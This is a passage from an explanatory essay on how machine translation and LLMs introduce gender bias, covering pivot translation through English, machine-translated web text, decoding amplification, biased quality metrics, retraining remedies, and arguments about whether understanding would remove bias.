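The Yiddish project offers stronger evidence that the training text matters. Katz and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on their collection plus some English. The resulting model beat the original on their tests and wrote more natural Yiddish. General-purpose models of similar size tended to write Yiddish that was too close to German and read like a translation. Since the two versions of Llama differ only in the additional training, that training must account for the improvement. It is less certain that the Germanized style came from bad web pages, because it could also have come from the much larger amount of German those models had probably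 seen.

### English as a middle language

English also dominates parallel text. In ParaCrawl, 39 of the 41 language pairs include English. A developer who wants to translate from German into Spanish but has little German–Spanish text can translate into English first and then into Spanish. This is called pivot translation, and it can lose information that both German and Spanish express.

| Step | If the doctor is a woman | If the doctor is a man |
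|---|---|---|
| German original | Meine Ärztin ist müde. | Mein Arzt ist müde. |
| English middle step | My doctor is tired. | My doctor is tired. |
| Spanish output, with a masculine default | Mi médico está cansado. | Mi médico está cansado. |
| Correct Spanish | Mi médica está cansada. | Mi médico está cansado. |

Each step can look correct by itself. "My doctor is tired" is a natural translation of the German, and *médico* is a possible translation of "doctor". But together the two steps turn the woman into a man, even though the German noun and its possessive both showed her gender.

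Improving only the step from English into Spanish can't solve this, because the sentences about the female doctor and the male doctor have already become the same English sentence. Both then get the same Spanish translation, and unless it is neutral, one doctor gets the wrong gender. If the system chooses the Spanish translation at random, the female doctor is as likely as the male doctor to be translated as masculine. The system has to translate directly into Spanish, pass the doctor's gender along as a tag, or write "my female doctor" in the English.

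Formality can disappear in the same way, as it apparently did when Google Translate turned polite German into casual Czech in 2022. The damage depends on the languages, though. If a Finnish *hän* becomes "he" in English and is then translated into Turkish, it becomes the neutral *o*, which removes the gender added in English.

English may still influence a system that translates directly between two other languages, through its training data. Suppose a website translates "Are you tired?" from English into many languages, using the informal *du* in German and the formal *vous* in French. Software that searches for matching German–French text will pair the two sentences because they mean roughly the same thing. A system trained on such pairs learns that *du* can correspond to *vous*, even though the pairs don't include the English. Whether an LLM that translates directly also uses English as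 an intermediate step internally is a separate question.

### How much of the web is machine translated

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped web sentences that were translations of each other, which yielded 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Of these translated sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups covering at least three languages. In the crawls as a whole, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation.

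The researchers inferred that machines had produced most of the groups of translations spanning many languages, because the quality was lower. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. The score can't show whether a person or a machine translated a particular sentence, but a company paying human translators for eight languages would be unlikely to get such poor results so regularly.

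Small languages had the most of this material. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. The subject matter was also narrower. Thompson and colleagues searched for 100 English sentences from the largest category, "conversation and opinion", and found that most came from low-quality articles on topics such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that website owners wrote these articles in English and translated them in bulk for advertising revenue. If a model learned a small language from such pages, its training data would contain a lot of advice translated from English and little about the lives of the people who speak the language.

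These crawls ended in February 2020. A 2026 analysis by Katz and colleagues found that 42.2% of the pages mC4 labels as Yiddish came from genuine Yiddish sources, at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew. One clue to machine translation was a web address showing that a page was one of many automatically generated language versions. Because mC4 is an older collection, the analysis doesn't establish how much of today's web is machine translated.

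People disagree about what counts as obvious machine translation. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection, speakers of 23 languages marked unnatural text, which included machine translation, lists of search terms and boilerplate. One Czech reader marked 34% of the documents as unnatural, and another marked 1%.

LLMs can't reliably tell machine translations from human ones either. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on translations without the originals. When given no examples, the models identified at most 30% of the machine translations into English. On EU legislation they did worse than chance, because each model flagged a larger share of the human translations than of the machine translations as machine-made. GPT-5, for instance, flagged 26% of the human translations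 and 20% of the machine ones.

Smaller models trained specifically for detection did well on machine translators they had seen in training but missed many more translations from unfamiliar systems. Longer passages were easier to classify. The most fluent translations were the hardest to detect, so filters will tend to remove the worst machine output and keep the best. Nothing in a fluent sentence such as "He is a doctor" shows that a machine supplied the pronoun.

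### Can biased output become training data?

Wikipedia is an obvious place for this to happen because developers use it as a source of relatively good text. Its Greenlandic edition had little text written by people who knew the language. According to a comment from Wikimedia's Language Committee, reposted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Machine translators had often produced nonsense, and the committee accepted a proposal to close the site. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, citing reporting from 2025, adds that many of the pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic.

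Bigger editions have more people to catch such errors. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors restricted several paid contributors after finding that their AI translations had added mistakes.

Mistakes on a small Wikipedia can spread to the text that developers use to train models. The Alemannic German edition uses a language code that officially belongs to a variety of Albanian, and Kreutzer and colleagues found Alemannic text under the Albanian code in OSCAR, a training collection. This is a labeling error rather than a biased translation.

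For gender, the argument for a feedback loop would run:

1. Machine translators use the masculine too often.
2. People publish their translations on the web.
3. Developers collect that text and can't filter all of it out.
4. So later translators use the masculine more often than they would have if they had learned only from human writing.

There is good evidence for the three premises, at least for the systems and collections that researchers have tested. The conclusion needs something more, because it depends on how far the machine translations lean and how much of the training text they make up. Let h be the masculine share in human writing for some ambiguous word, m the share in machine translations, and a the proportion of the training text that is machine translated. The masculine share a new system learns from is

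s = (1 − a)h + am

Suppose that h is 0.7 and a is 0.3, which is roughly the machine-translated share of the Yiddish pages. If earlier translators matched human writing, m and s are also 0.7, and the loop changes nothing. If decoding made them produce the masculine every time, m is 1 and s rises to 0.79. If the new system also always produces the masculine, the next one still learns from a share of 0.79, because m can't go above 1. The share rises further only if machine translation makes up more of the training text. If a were 0.6, s would reach 0.88.

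A feedback loop in which translation systems learn from machine-translated text could strengthen a bias without making it grow forever, but only if the systems show that bias more strongly than human writers do. Thompson and colleagues warn of the danger of training on such text but don't test it. To test it properly, researchers would train two otherwise identical systems, one with machine-translated text and one without, and compare their defaults.

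Machine-translated text can also be useful. Kreutzer and colleagues think models may still learn from the information in it, though training on it could exaggerate typical machine phrasing. Some researchers use it on purpose, as the title of *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) indicates. For a language with very few texts, a translated encyclopedia article may be better than none, if the translation system handles the language better than those used for Greenlandic.

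Better translators will lower m for new pages, but not for old ones. If someone translated a Turkish page about a doctor with Google Translate in 2017, before it offered both genders, the translation still gives only one, and crawlers will keep collecting it as long as it stays online.

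## How training and decoding strengthen a bias, and whether retraining removes it

A translation system's output can be more one-sided than the text it learned from. Researchers call this amplification, and it helps explain how the systems tested in *Assumed Identities* could give most occupations a single gender.

### How 60% becomes 100%

Suppose that in the training text, 60% of the French translations of "I am tired" are masculine and 40% are feminine, and nothing in the English distinguishes them. Training adjusts the model to make the examples it sees as probable as possible. If q is the probability it gives the masculine, the average penalty per example is

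L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. So in the ideal case, training only reproduces the split in the data. The amplification comes from decoding, which picks the most likely form and so writes *fatigué* every time.

Some amplification can happen before decoding starts, because real models don't match their training data exactly. Without audio, the speech translator that Conti and colleagues tested favored *diventato* much more strongly than its training text did.

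Decoding can also fall between always choosing the likeliest form and sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls this. With two candidates, the masculine share of the output is

q^(1/T) ÷ [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

| Temperature | Masculine share of output when q = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
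| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| Close to 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% |

By the same arithmetic, balancing the data can't produce a mix of masculine and feminine outputs for any one sentence if decoding always takes the most likely form. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.51, the output for this sentence is still all masculine, and at 0.49 it becomes all feminine. Over many different sentences the change is more gradual, because q varies from one to the next.

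### What sampling costs

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared sampling with beam search for translating German into English. To give both methods the same BLEU score, which measures closeness to a human translation, they stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data. Its score was then 16.2, the same as that of a fully trained model with sampling.

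Sampling produced 35% of the instances of "she" that it should have, and beam search only 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and it never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

That comparison may overstate the effect of beam search, since a barely trained model may not have learned much about "she" under any decoding method. The tests with fully trained models are better evidence. In translations from German or French into English, the share of masculine pronouns rose as the temperature fell. In translations into German, the share of *sie* rose, which is more common than *er* because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she". Decoding evidently strengthens whichever form is more common, masculine or feminine.

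Sampling makes translations worse overall, though. The fully trained model gained about 14 BLEU points when Roberts and colleagues switched from sampling to search. Sampling adds randomness to the choice of every word, not just the gendered ones. If each word has a 2% chance of being a bad choice, a 20-word sentence has only a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing none. Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes this worse by teaching the model to give some probability to words that don't appear in the correct translation. This does little harm under search, but sampling sometimes picks those words.

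A translator could vary gender without this drawback by using search to write the sentence and then choosing at random between the finished versions, "Je suis fatigué" and "Je suis fatiguée". The software would need to know which words depend on the speaker's gender, as Fairslator does, and it would still misgender half the speakers.

### Lost words and split words

Amplification affects vocabulary too. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of system on European Parliament speeches and had them translate the same sentences they had learned from, which should have been the easiest possible test. Yet the output was less varied than the original translations on all nine measures of variety. In French, the 1,000 most common words made up 79.8% of the original translations and 82.0% of the transformer's output.

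The counts for the French word for "president" show what happens to a rare feminine form:

| Text | *président* | *présidente* | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.6% |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.5% |
| Older neural system (LSTM) | 95,272 | 291 | 0.3% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 0.7% |

The transformer lost 59% of the feminine forms and less than 1% of the masculine ones. These counts combine presidents whose gender is clear from the English with those whose gender isn't, so some of the missing feminine forms are plain errors and others may be masculine defaults.

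Rare forms have another possible disadvantage. Neural translators and LLMs write in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer decides where to split, and it tends to keep common words whole. Spanish *doctor* might be one token and *doctora* two, *doctor* and *a*. The model then has to get two predictions right:

P(*doctora*) = P(*doctor*) × P(*a* | *doctor*)

Splitting a word into pieces gives the model an extra chance to make an error, though it does not necessarily lower the word's total probability. The rarer pieces may also have appeared rarely in the training data.

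Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, examined how splitting words into pieces relates to gender bias. They asked native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew for the masculine and feminine forms of 40 job titles, and checked how two translation models, OPUS-MT and mBART50, split them. The models usually split feminine forms into more pieces. OPUS-MT also split forms that went against stereotype into more pieces, and the larger the difference in pieces, the less accurately it produced those forms (correlations between −0.37 and −0.41).

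But words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces are also rarer. Once Eluz and colleagues took frequency in the training text into account, the number of pieces no longer had a significant effect in any of the three languages, though with only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, they could have missed a small effect. They also added the job titles to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that it would stop splitting them. In German, this narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine accuracy only slightly and lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. In Hebrew, the gap widened and the translations got worse. Splitting seems to be mostly a symptom of rarity, so if a company publishes its tokenizer but not its training data, outsiders can use the splits to tell roughly which forms were rare.

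Making a system faster can also hurt the rarer forms. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested an English–German system on short sentences that reveal the person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" They combined several ways of speeding it up, including using a smaller decoder and storing the model's numbers less precisely, which cut translation time by 80% and BLEU by 9%, from 27.2 to 24.7. Accuracy for women in typically male jobs fell by 53%, from 31.6% to 14.8%, while accuracy for men in the same jobs fell only from 74.2% to 70.3%.

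Replacing beam search with greedy search, which keeps only the most likely next token, did little damage by itself. This makes sense because both methods look for the most probable translation. Changes to the model caused the larger losses, and a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed most of them.

### Quality scores that favor the masculine

Developers often use automatic quality scores to choose training data or to pick the best of several translations. Many of these scores come from quality estimation metrics, programs that rate a translation without comparing it to a human one. If a metric rates masculine forms slightly higher, choosing by its scores can turn that small difference into a one-sided result, much as decoding does.

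Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 translation-quality metrics on pairs of professional translations that differed only in gender. When the English didn't reveal the gender, most metrics scored the masculine version higher. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones.

When the sentence itself revealed a person's gender, ten of the 11 metrics made more mistakes about women than about men. Adding an earlier sentence that revealed the gender, together with a machine translation of it, widened the difference. One metric, CometKiwi 22, made fewer mistakes overall with the translated context than with the English alone, but its error rate for women was now 6.7 times its rate for men. GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted to act as a metric, gave the right and wrong translations identical scores in 38% of these cases, so a developer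 couldn't have used its scores to choose between them.

To see how a metric would affect training data, Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical cutoff to Italian translations scored by CometKiwi 23 XXL. It kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. Suppose 48% of the translations of some sentence are masculine before filtering. Afterwards the masculine share is

(0.48 × 0.75) ÷ (0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.63) = 52%

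The filter moved the share by only four points, but that changed which form was in the majority. A system that learned these shares and always chose the more likely form would switch from using only feminine forms to using only masculine ones.

A metric's bias has a less predictable effect when the metric is used to choose among finished translations. Zaranis and colleagues had the TowerInstruct model write 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence and used a metric to pick one. Compared with greedy search, CometKiwi 22 widened the gap between masculine and feminine output slightly, from 45.7 to 46.8 on their scale, while CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5. Both improved general quality. Yet the XXL metric had shown the stronger preference for the masculine when scoring translations that differed only in gender. A metric's preference in a controlled test therefore doesn't reliably predict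 its effect on the choice among translations that differ in many ways.

For the 2025 WMT contest, *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten metrics on 8,771 texts about people at work, with masculine and feminine translations into 11 languages. It paired these with English, Finnish and Turkish originals wherever a metric supported them. Every metric gave the two versions significantly different scores. The masculine version scored higher for jobs such as ship's engineer and plumber, and the feminine version for jobs such as midwife and childcare worker, but the largest differences favored the masculine. The difference also tended to grow with the share of gendered words in a text, as if the metrics were penalizing the same choice several times.

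FairQE, a system from 2026, tries to correct the scores. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4.1 mini looks for words in the source that reveal a person's gender or leave it open.
2. It writes versions of the translation with other genders, including a neutral one where possible.
3. An ordinary metric scores all the versions, and GPT-4.1 mini separately rates the translation while taking the gender cues into account.
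4. FairQE combines the two ratings. The more the metric's scores vary with gender, the more weight the LLM's rating gets.

For an ambiguous sentence, the LLM's weight is w = B/(1 + B), where B is five times the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores. If those scores are 0.84 and 0.80, B is 0.2 and the LLM's rating counts for one-sixth of the result.

With CometKiwi 22 as the metric, FairQE raised the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores for Spanish from 0.983 to 0.995, where 1 means no preference. When the source revealed the gender, accuracy for Hindi rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. Its scores also agreed more closely with human ratings of general quality. However, FairQE still scored neutral translations below gendered ones, so a developer who used it to select translations could discourage neutral wording. It also needs several LLM calls per translation, which would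 be costly for filtering millions of sentences.

### Retraining on balanced text

The most direct remedy is to give the model more balanced examples. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) compared two ways of doing this through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text.

For the first, they took the training sentences with words such as "he" or "mother", swapped the genders in the English, and had their existing system translate the results. They added these to the originals. For the second, they wrote just 388 sentences on the pattern "The engineer finished her work", with a "his" and a "her" version for each of 194 jobs. They tested the models on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun usually reveals one worker's gender. The results for German were:

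| Version of the system | BLEU | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1% |
| Fine-tuned on swapped and original sentences | 42.5 | 64.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences until it stopped improving on them | 36.5 | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences with a penalty for forgetting | 42.2 | 74.2% |
| Original output with genders corrected by the fourth version | 42.5 | 81.7% |

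A few minutes of training on 388 sentences improved gender accuracy far more than hours of training on the swapped text. Accuracy still reached 71.2% when Saunders and Byrne replaced every job in the 388 sentences that also appeared in the test, so the model hadn't just memorized job titles. The swapped sentences probably helped less because the system that translated them was biased toward masculine forms. In Hebrew, training on them lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 48.3%.

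The cost of the small set is that the model starts to forget how to translate everything else. The fifth version in the table limits this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss L:

L′ = L + λ × (sum over j of Fⱼ(θⱼ − oⱼ)²)

Here oⱼ is the original value of one of the model's internal numbers and θⱼ is its new value. Fⱼ estimates how much that number matters for ordinary translation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore keeps important numbers close to their original values and lets the others change more.

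The last version avoids most of the damage in another way. The original system translates the sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with different genders, and the fine-tuned model chooses among them. Because the model can change only gendered forms, it is unlikely to make the rest of the translation worse. The method also works on output from someone else's system. On Google Translate output collected for a 2019 study, it raised accuracy for German from 59.4% to 80.0%.

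Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data can also limit forgetting. According to *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Costa-jussà and de Jorge did this with a balanced set of naturally occurring sentences.

Fine-tuning on balanced sentences can reduce one bias but increase another. Eluz and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of OPUS-MT that represents individual tokens. The model became more accurate about gender and favored masculine forms less, with little change in BLEU. But in German and Spanish, the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical jobs grew.

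All these tests mainly measure whether a system follows a cue, which is where balanced examples should help most. They show much less about what the system does when there is no cue. For the mechanic referred to as "they", the modified OPUS-MT that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested only replaced a masculine default with a feminine one in Ukrainian.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

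LLM developers usually retrain their models in two further ways. The first, instruction tuning, continues training on requests paired with good answers, which lets users ask for neutral wording or mention that the doctor is a woman. It can also shift the default gender. When there was no gender cue, TowerInstruct used feminine forms more often than TowerBase. The direction of the shift presumably depends on the examples. If most answers to ambiguous requests are masculine, the model learns to give masculine answers. Instruction tuning can also cause forgetting.

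Preference training uses comparisons. People or an automatic metric judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better one more likely. In a common version, the ideal result is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the score of answer y, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its old behavior. Suppose the masculine starts at 60% and a metric scores it 0.02 higher than the feminine. If β is also 0.02, the odds of the masculine rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e, or about 4.1, which is a probability of 80%. Even sampling would then give a masculine translation four times out of five.

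The damage can be worse if developers record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A metric that scores the masculine form slightly higher then produces the same training example as one that scores it much higher. Developers could avoid this by treating answers that differ only in an unspecified gender as ties, or by marking a neutral answer as better. The second option would teach the model to avoid guessing, but it would make some sentences stiff. A metric that gives neutral wording lower scores would counteract this training.

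### Should developers have to fix the data first?

In 2019 the European Union's expert group on AI advised developers to deal with biases in a dataset before training on it. Saunders and Byrne object that this assumes the source of the bias is obvious and easy to adjust. The argument against requiring it for every dataset can be set out as follows:

1. A neural translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, too many for people to correct by hand.
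2. Automatic correction has to change both halves of each pair and every word that agrees with the changed one, so it makes mistakes.
3. Systems trained on automatically balanced text translate worse, and many are hardly less biased toward masculine forms.
4. Fine-tuning a finished system on a small balanced set reduces that bias far more, at little cost.
5. So developers should not have to debias every dataset before training.

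The first premise is hard to dispute, because Saunders and Byrne's English–German data had 17.5 million sentence pairs. At five seconds a sentence, one person working day and night would need about five and a half years to go through both sentences in every pair.

Experiments also support the third premise. In 2021, researchers trained English–German systems from scratch on text they had balanced in three ways. Deleting sentences until "he" and "she" words balanced in English lowered BLEU by 4.5 points, and masculine translations then outnumbered feminine ones by more than seven to one on a test where they should have been equal. "Engineers say" has no gendered word in English, but its German translation usually has the masculine *Ingenieure*. Duplicating sentences to balance the text raised gender accuracy by about 3% in relative terms and lowered BLEU by about 5%. Adding gender-swapped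 sentences did the least harm, but still lowered BLEU by 1.6 points.

However, these results are evidence only against the methods of 2021, and the second premise has become weaker since then. To build their test, Filandrianos and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, translate texts and then change only the gender of the worker. A newer Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs and found no other difference in 87% to 98% of them, depending on the language. Many of the differences it flagged were legitimate changes to words that had to agree in gender. A developer could use the same method to make far better gender-swapped training text than Saunders and Byrne had, but a new experiment would have to test whether it works better than 388 handmade sentences.

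Developers can also add labels to training data instead of balancing it. For *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), researchers labeled recorded TED talks with the speaker's gender, based on the pronouns in each speaker's profile. Systems that used the labels were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on gendered words in Italian and French, with no loss of general quality. The labels work because they supply the speaker's gender, while balancing only changes how often each gendered form appears.

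The fourth premise holds only for biases that someone thought to cover in the small set. A model can learn about job titles and pronouns from sentences like "The engineer finished her work", but those sentences don't correct the effect of web text in which "girl" often appears next to "naked" or "hot". A developer who never examines the data may not know that there is anything to correct. The argument is therefore a convincing case against requiring every dataset to be free of bias before training starts, but it doesn't justify failing to examine the data.

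## Whether native-level understanding would remove bias

Engineers try to reduce bias with balanced data and retraining, but critics of machine translation have long offered a simpler explanation, that machines distort texts because they don't understand them. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, wrote that a good translator of a novel needs native or near-native command of the target language and a good knowledge of the source language, preferably from living among its speakers. The translator also needs some imagination and should know something about the author's life and the society in the novel.

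Applied to bias, the argument is:

1. Machine translators don't understand the source and target languages as a native speaker of both does.
2. A translator with that understanding would not add or change details the way machines do.
3. So machines distort texts because they lack this understanding, and a machine that had it would be free of bias.

The first premise gets most of the attention. The second is easier to test, because some people really are native speakers of two languages.

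"Understanding" is also a loose word for several abilities. A translator who reads "The doctor took off her coat" has to use the cue "her" to choose the feminine German *Ärztin*. "The doctor is pregnant" has no such pronoun, so the translator needs knowledge of the world. Anyone translating the German "Ich drücke dir die Daumen" has to recognize that English speakers don't wish a friend luck by saying "I press my thumbs for you." A machine can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another, and each would prevent different distortions.

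### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is about knowledge of the world. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator will usually need different words for the two. Readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could do the same.

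Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that the meaning of any word could be settled by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second. He also rejected the idea of supplying the machine with the missing facts. That would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought was a fantasy because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

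Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen." Nobody had to write the encyclopedia he thought a program would need, because ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about the sizes of boxes and playpens, and a model learns from it while training to predict the next word. A current LLM can translate the sentence correctly and explain why the box can't be in a writing pen.

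Progress on such sentences was uneven, though. The computer scientist Ernest Davis collected simple ones that tripped up translators and retested them for years. In *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023), he gives results for six systems from March 2023, including ChatGPT and Bing Chat, which he presumed were running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the sentences, with French as the target language except for the soup, which is in Spanish:

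| English sentence | What the translator has to know | Correct in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working. | People stop laboring, machines stop functioning | Google Translate, DeepL, Bing Chat |
| I've been interviewing a lot of people, and people like Biden. | "Like" is a verb here | ChatGPT, Bing Chat |
| The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos. | Jalapeños make soup spicy, not warm | DeepL |
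| They gave birth. | People who give birth are nearly always women | Systran |
| The cat that I gave to my sister is pregnant. | Pregnant cats are female | Bing Translate |

Davis warns that his list is not a benchmark, since he chose sentences that some system got wrong. Still, Bing Chat failed ten of the 20 sentences and variants in his tally, and six of those failures were about gender. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of them. In a sentence where a doctor "and her sister" shouted to someone, Google Translate, Bing Translate and ChatGPT used the masculine *ils* for the two women. When Davis changed the doctor to a secretary, all three switched to the correct *elles*. The systems could evidently use the cue "her", but did so only when it agreed with the stereotype.

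Systems in late 2026 are far stronger than those Davis tested, but their makers publish little evidence about how they handle this kind of sentence. MultiLingual's *Beyond the Marketing* complains that companies promising to capture "true meaning" rarely release test data with that promise.

### Words without experience

The cognitive scientist and translator Douglas Hofstadter tested Google Translate for his Atlantic essay *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). He gave it a passage about a couple who own everything in pairs, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the output, "sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes", didn't show which items were his and which were hers. Hofstadter's own French version made this clear by adding a few words, "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui". When he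 had Google Translate turn that version back into English, it produced "his own car and his own car".

Google Translate made a similar error with a German passage about university life in Vienna. One sentence said that women scholars, *Wissenschaftlerinnen*, had no place there at all. Google Translate translated the word as "scientists", which left out that they were women, the point of the sentence.

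Both source texts gave the gender, so better use of cues would have prevented these errors. Hofstadter argued that the program made them because it processed words with no ideas, memories or experiences behind them, and he predicted that even much bigger databases wouldn't help. He thought machines could in principle understand language, but would first need something like a person's inner life.

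The prediction about databases has held up poorly, although later systems also differ in design. According to Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?*, Hofstadter acknowledged by 2022 that the programs had improved. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepted much of his criticism of Google Translate but argued that translators don't need to have experienced what they translate.

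Hofstadter's method supports that objection. In a Chinese memoir he found a phrase that reads, character by character, "south book room go walk". He couldn't make sense of it until he learned from a web search that it was the title of an aide to the Qing emperors. He had no experience of the Qing court, but he needed only a piece of information and the good sense to notice that he lacked it.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to what speakers intend to communicate about the world. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages and eventually impersonates one of the two people. The impersonation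 fails when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

The sensible advice chatbots now give about bears doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller, because the chatbots' training text mentions bears often, whereas the octopus had never come across one. Whether or not their argument holds, it doesn't help much with the Finnish doctor. Suppose the octopus meets several doctors, learns exactly what a doctor is, and then has to translate "Hän on lääkäri" into English. It still doesn't know whether this doctor is a man or a woman, because knowing what a word refers to is different from knowing which person a message is about.

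### Do LLMs translate through English?

Another worry is that LLMs understand everything as an English speaker would, because they learn mostly from English text. If a model turned each text into English internally, a Spanish translation could lose the fact that a German *Ärztin* is a female doctor, just as in pivot translation.

Researchers can look for this with a method called the logit lens. An LLM processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's result into a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's result, which shows the word that result is closest to.

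Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used this method on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task the model had to translate single words, such as the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the first 40 favored no language, layers 41 to 70 favored the English word, and only the last ten favored the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues think the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating through English as these results might suggest, because much of the content of the middle layers had no bearing on the next word.

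*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined whole sentences from four newer models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the earlier layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which had the most multilingual training. This happened much more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the". To test whether this affected the output, Schut and colleagues pushed the models toward a topic by adding numbers derived from sentences about it. Numbers from English sentences worked better than numbers from sentences in the language the model was writing.

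*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixes of languages and found that they formed shared representations even without English or any other dominant language. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found both language-specific and language-independent mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the language-independent ones more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. LLMs therefore seem to normally form representations shared across languages, and these are closer to English when English dominates the training text.

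None of these experiments measured whether details get lost during translation. Each layer of the largest Llama 2 model represents each piece of text with 8,192 numbers. Those numbers can be close to the ones for the English word "doctor" and still encode that the doctor is a woman, which the English word alone doesn't show. The model can also draw on the original German at every step.

A direct test would be to have an LLM translate matched German sentences about male and female doctors into Spanish, then compare its errors with those it makes when translating the same sentences from English. If the translations from German nearly always kept the doctor's gender, the resemblance to English in the model's middle layers would be harmless, at least for gender.

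### Correct but foreign

English can also influence the phrasing of a translation. The languagehat post describes an American advertisement that asked people to imagine water pollution as rubber duckies. ChatGPT translated "rubber duckies" into Spanish as *patitos de hule*, which is grammatical and means the right toy. But rubber ducks are an icon in the United States, and a colleague from Mexico City found it bizarre to build the whole message around them. Years earlier, the human translators had chosen *juguetes*, "toys".

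Native speakers notice this difference between correct and natural translations. In a study published in 2026, 132 Czech speakers rated translations by GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and a third model higher for grammar than for naturalness. LLMs can handle idiom, though. In *A Comparative Study of Humans and AI on Nuanced Language Translation*, GPT-4 was more accurate overall than either the human translators or DeepL at translating English figurative language, slang and sarcasm into French. The study used only 78 sentences, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking.

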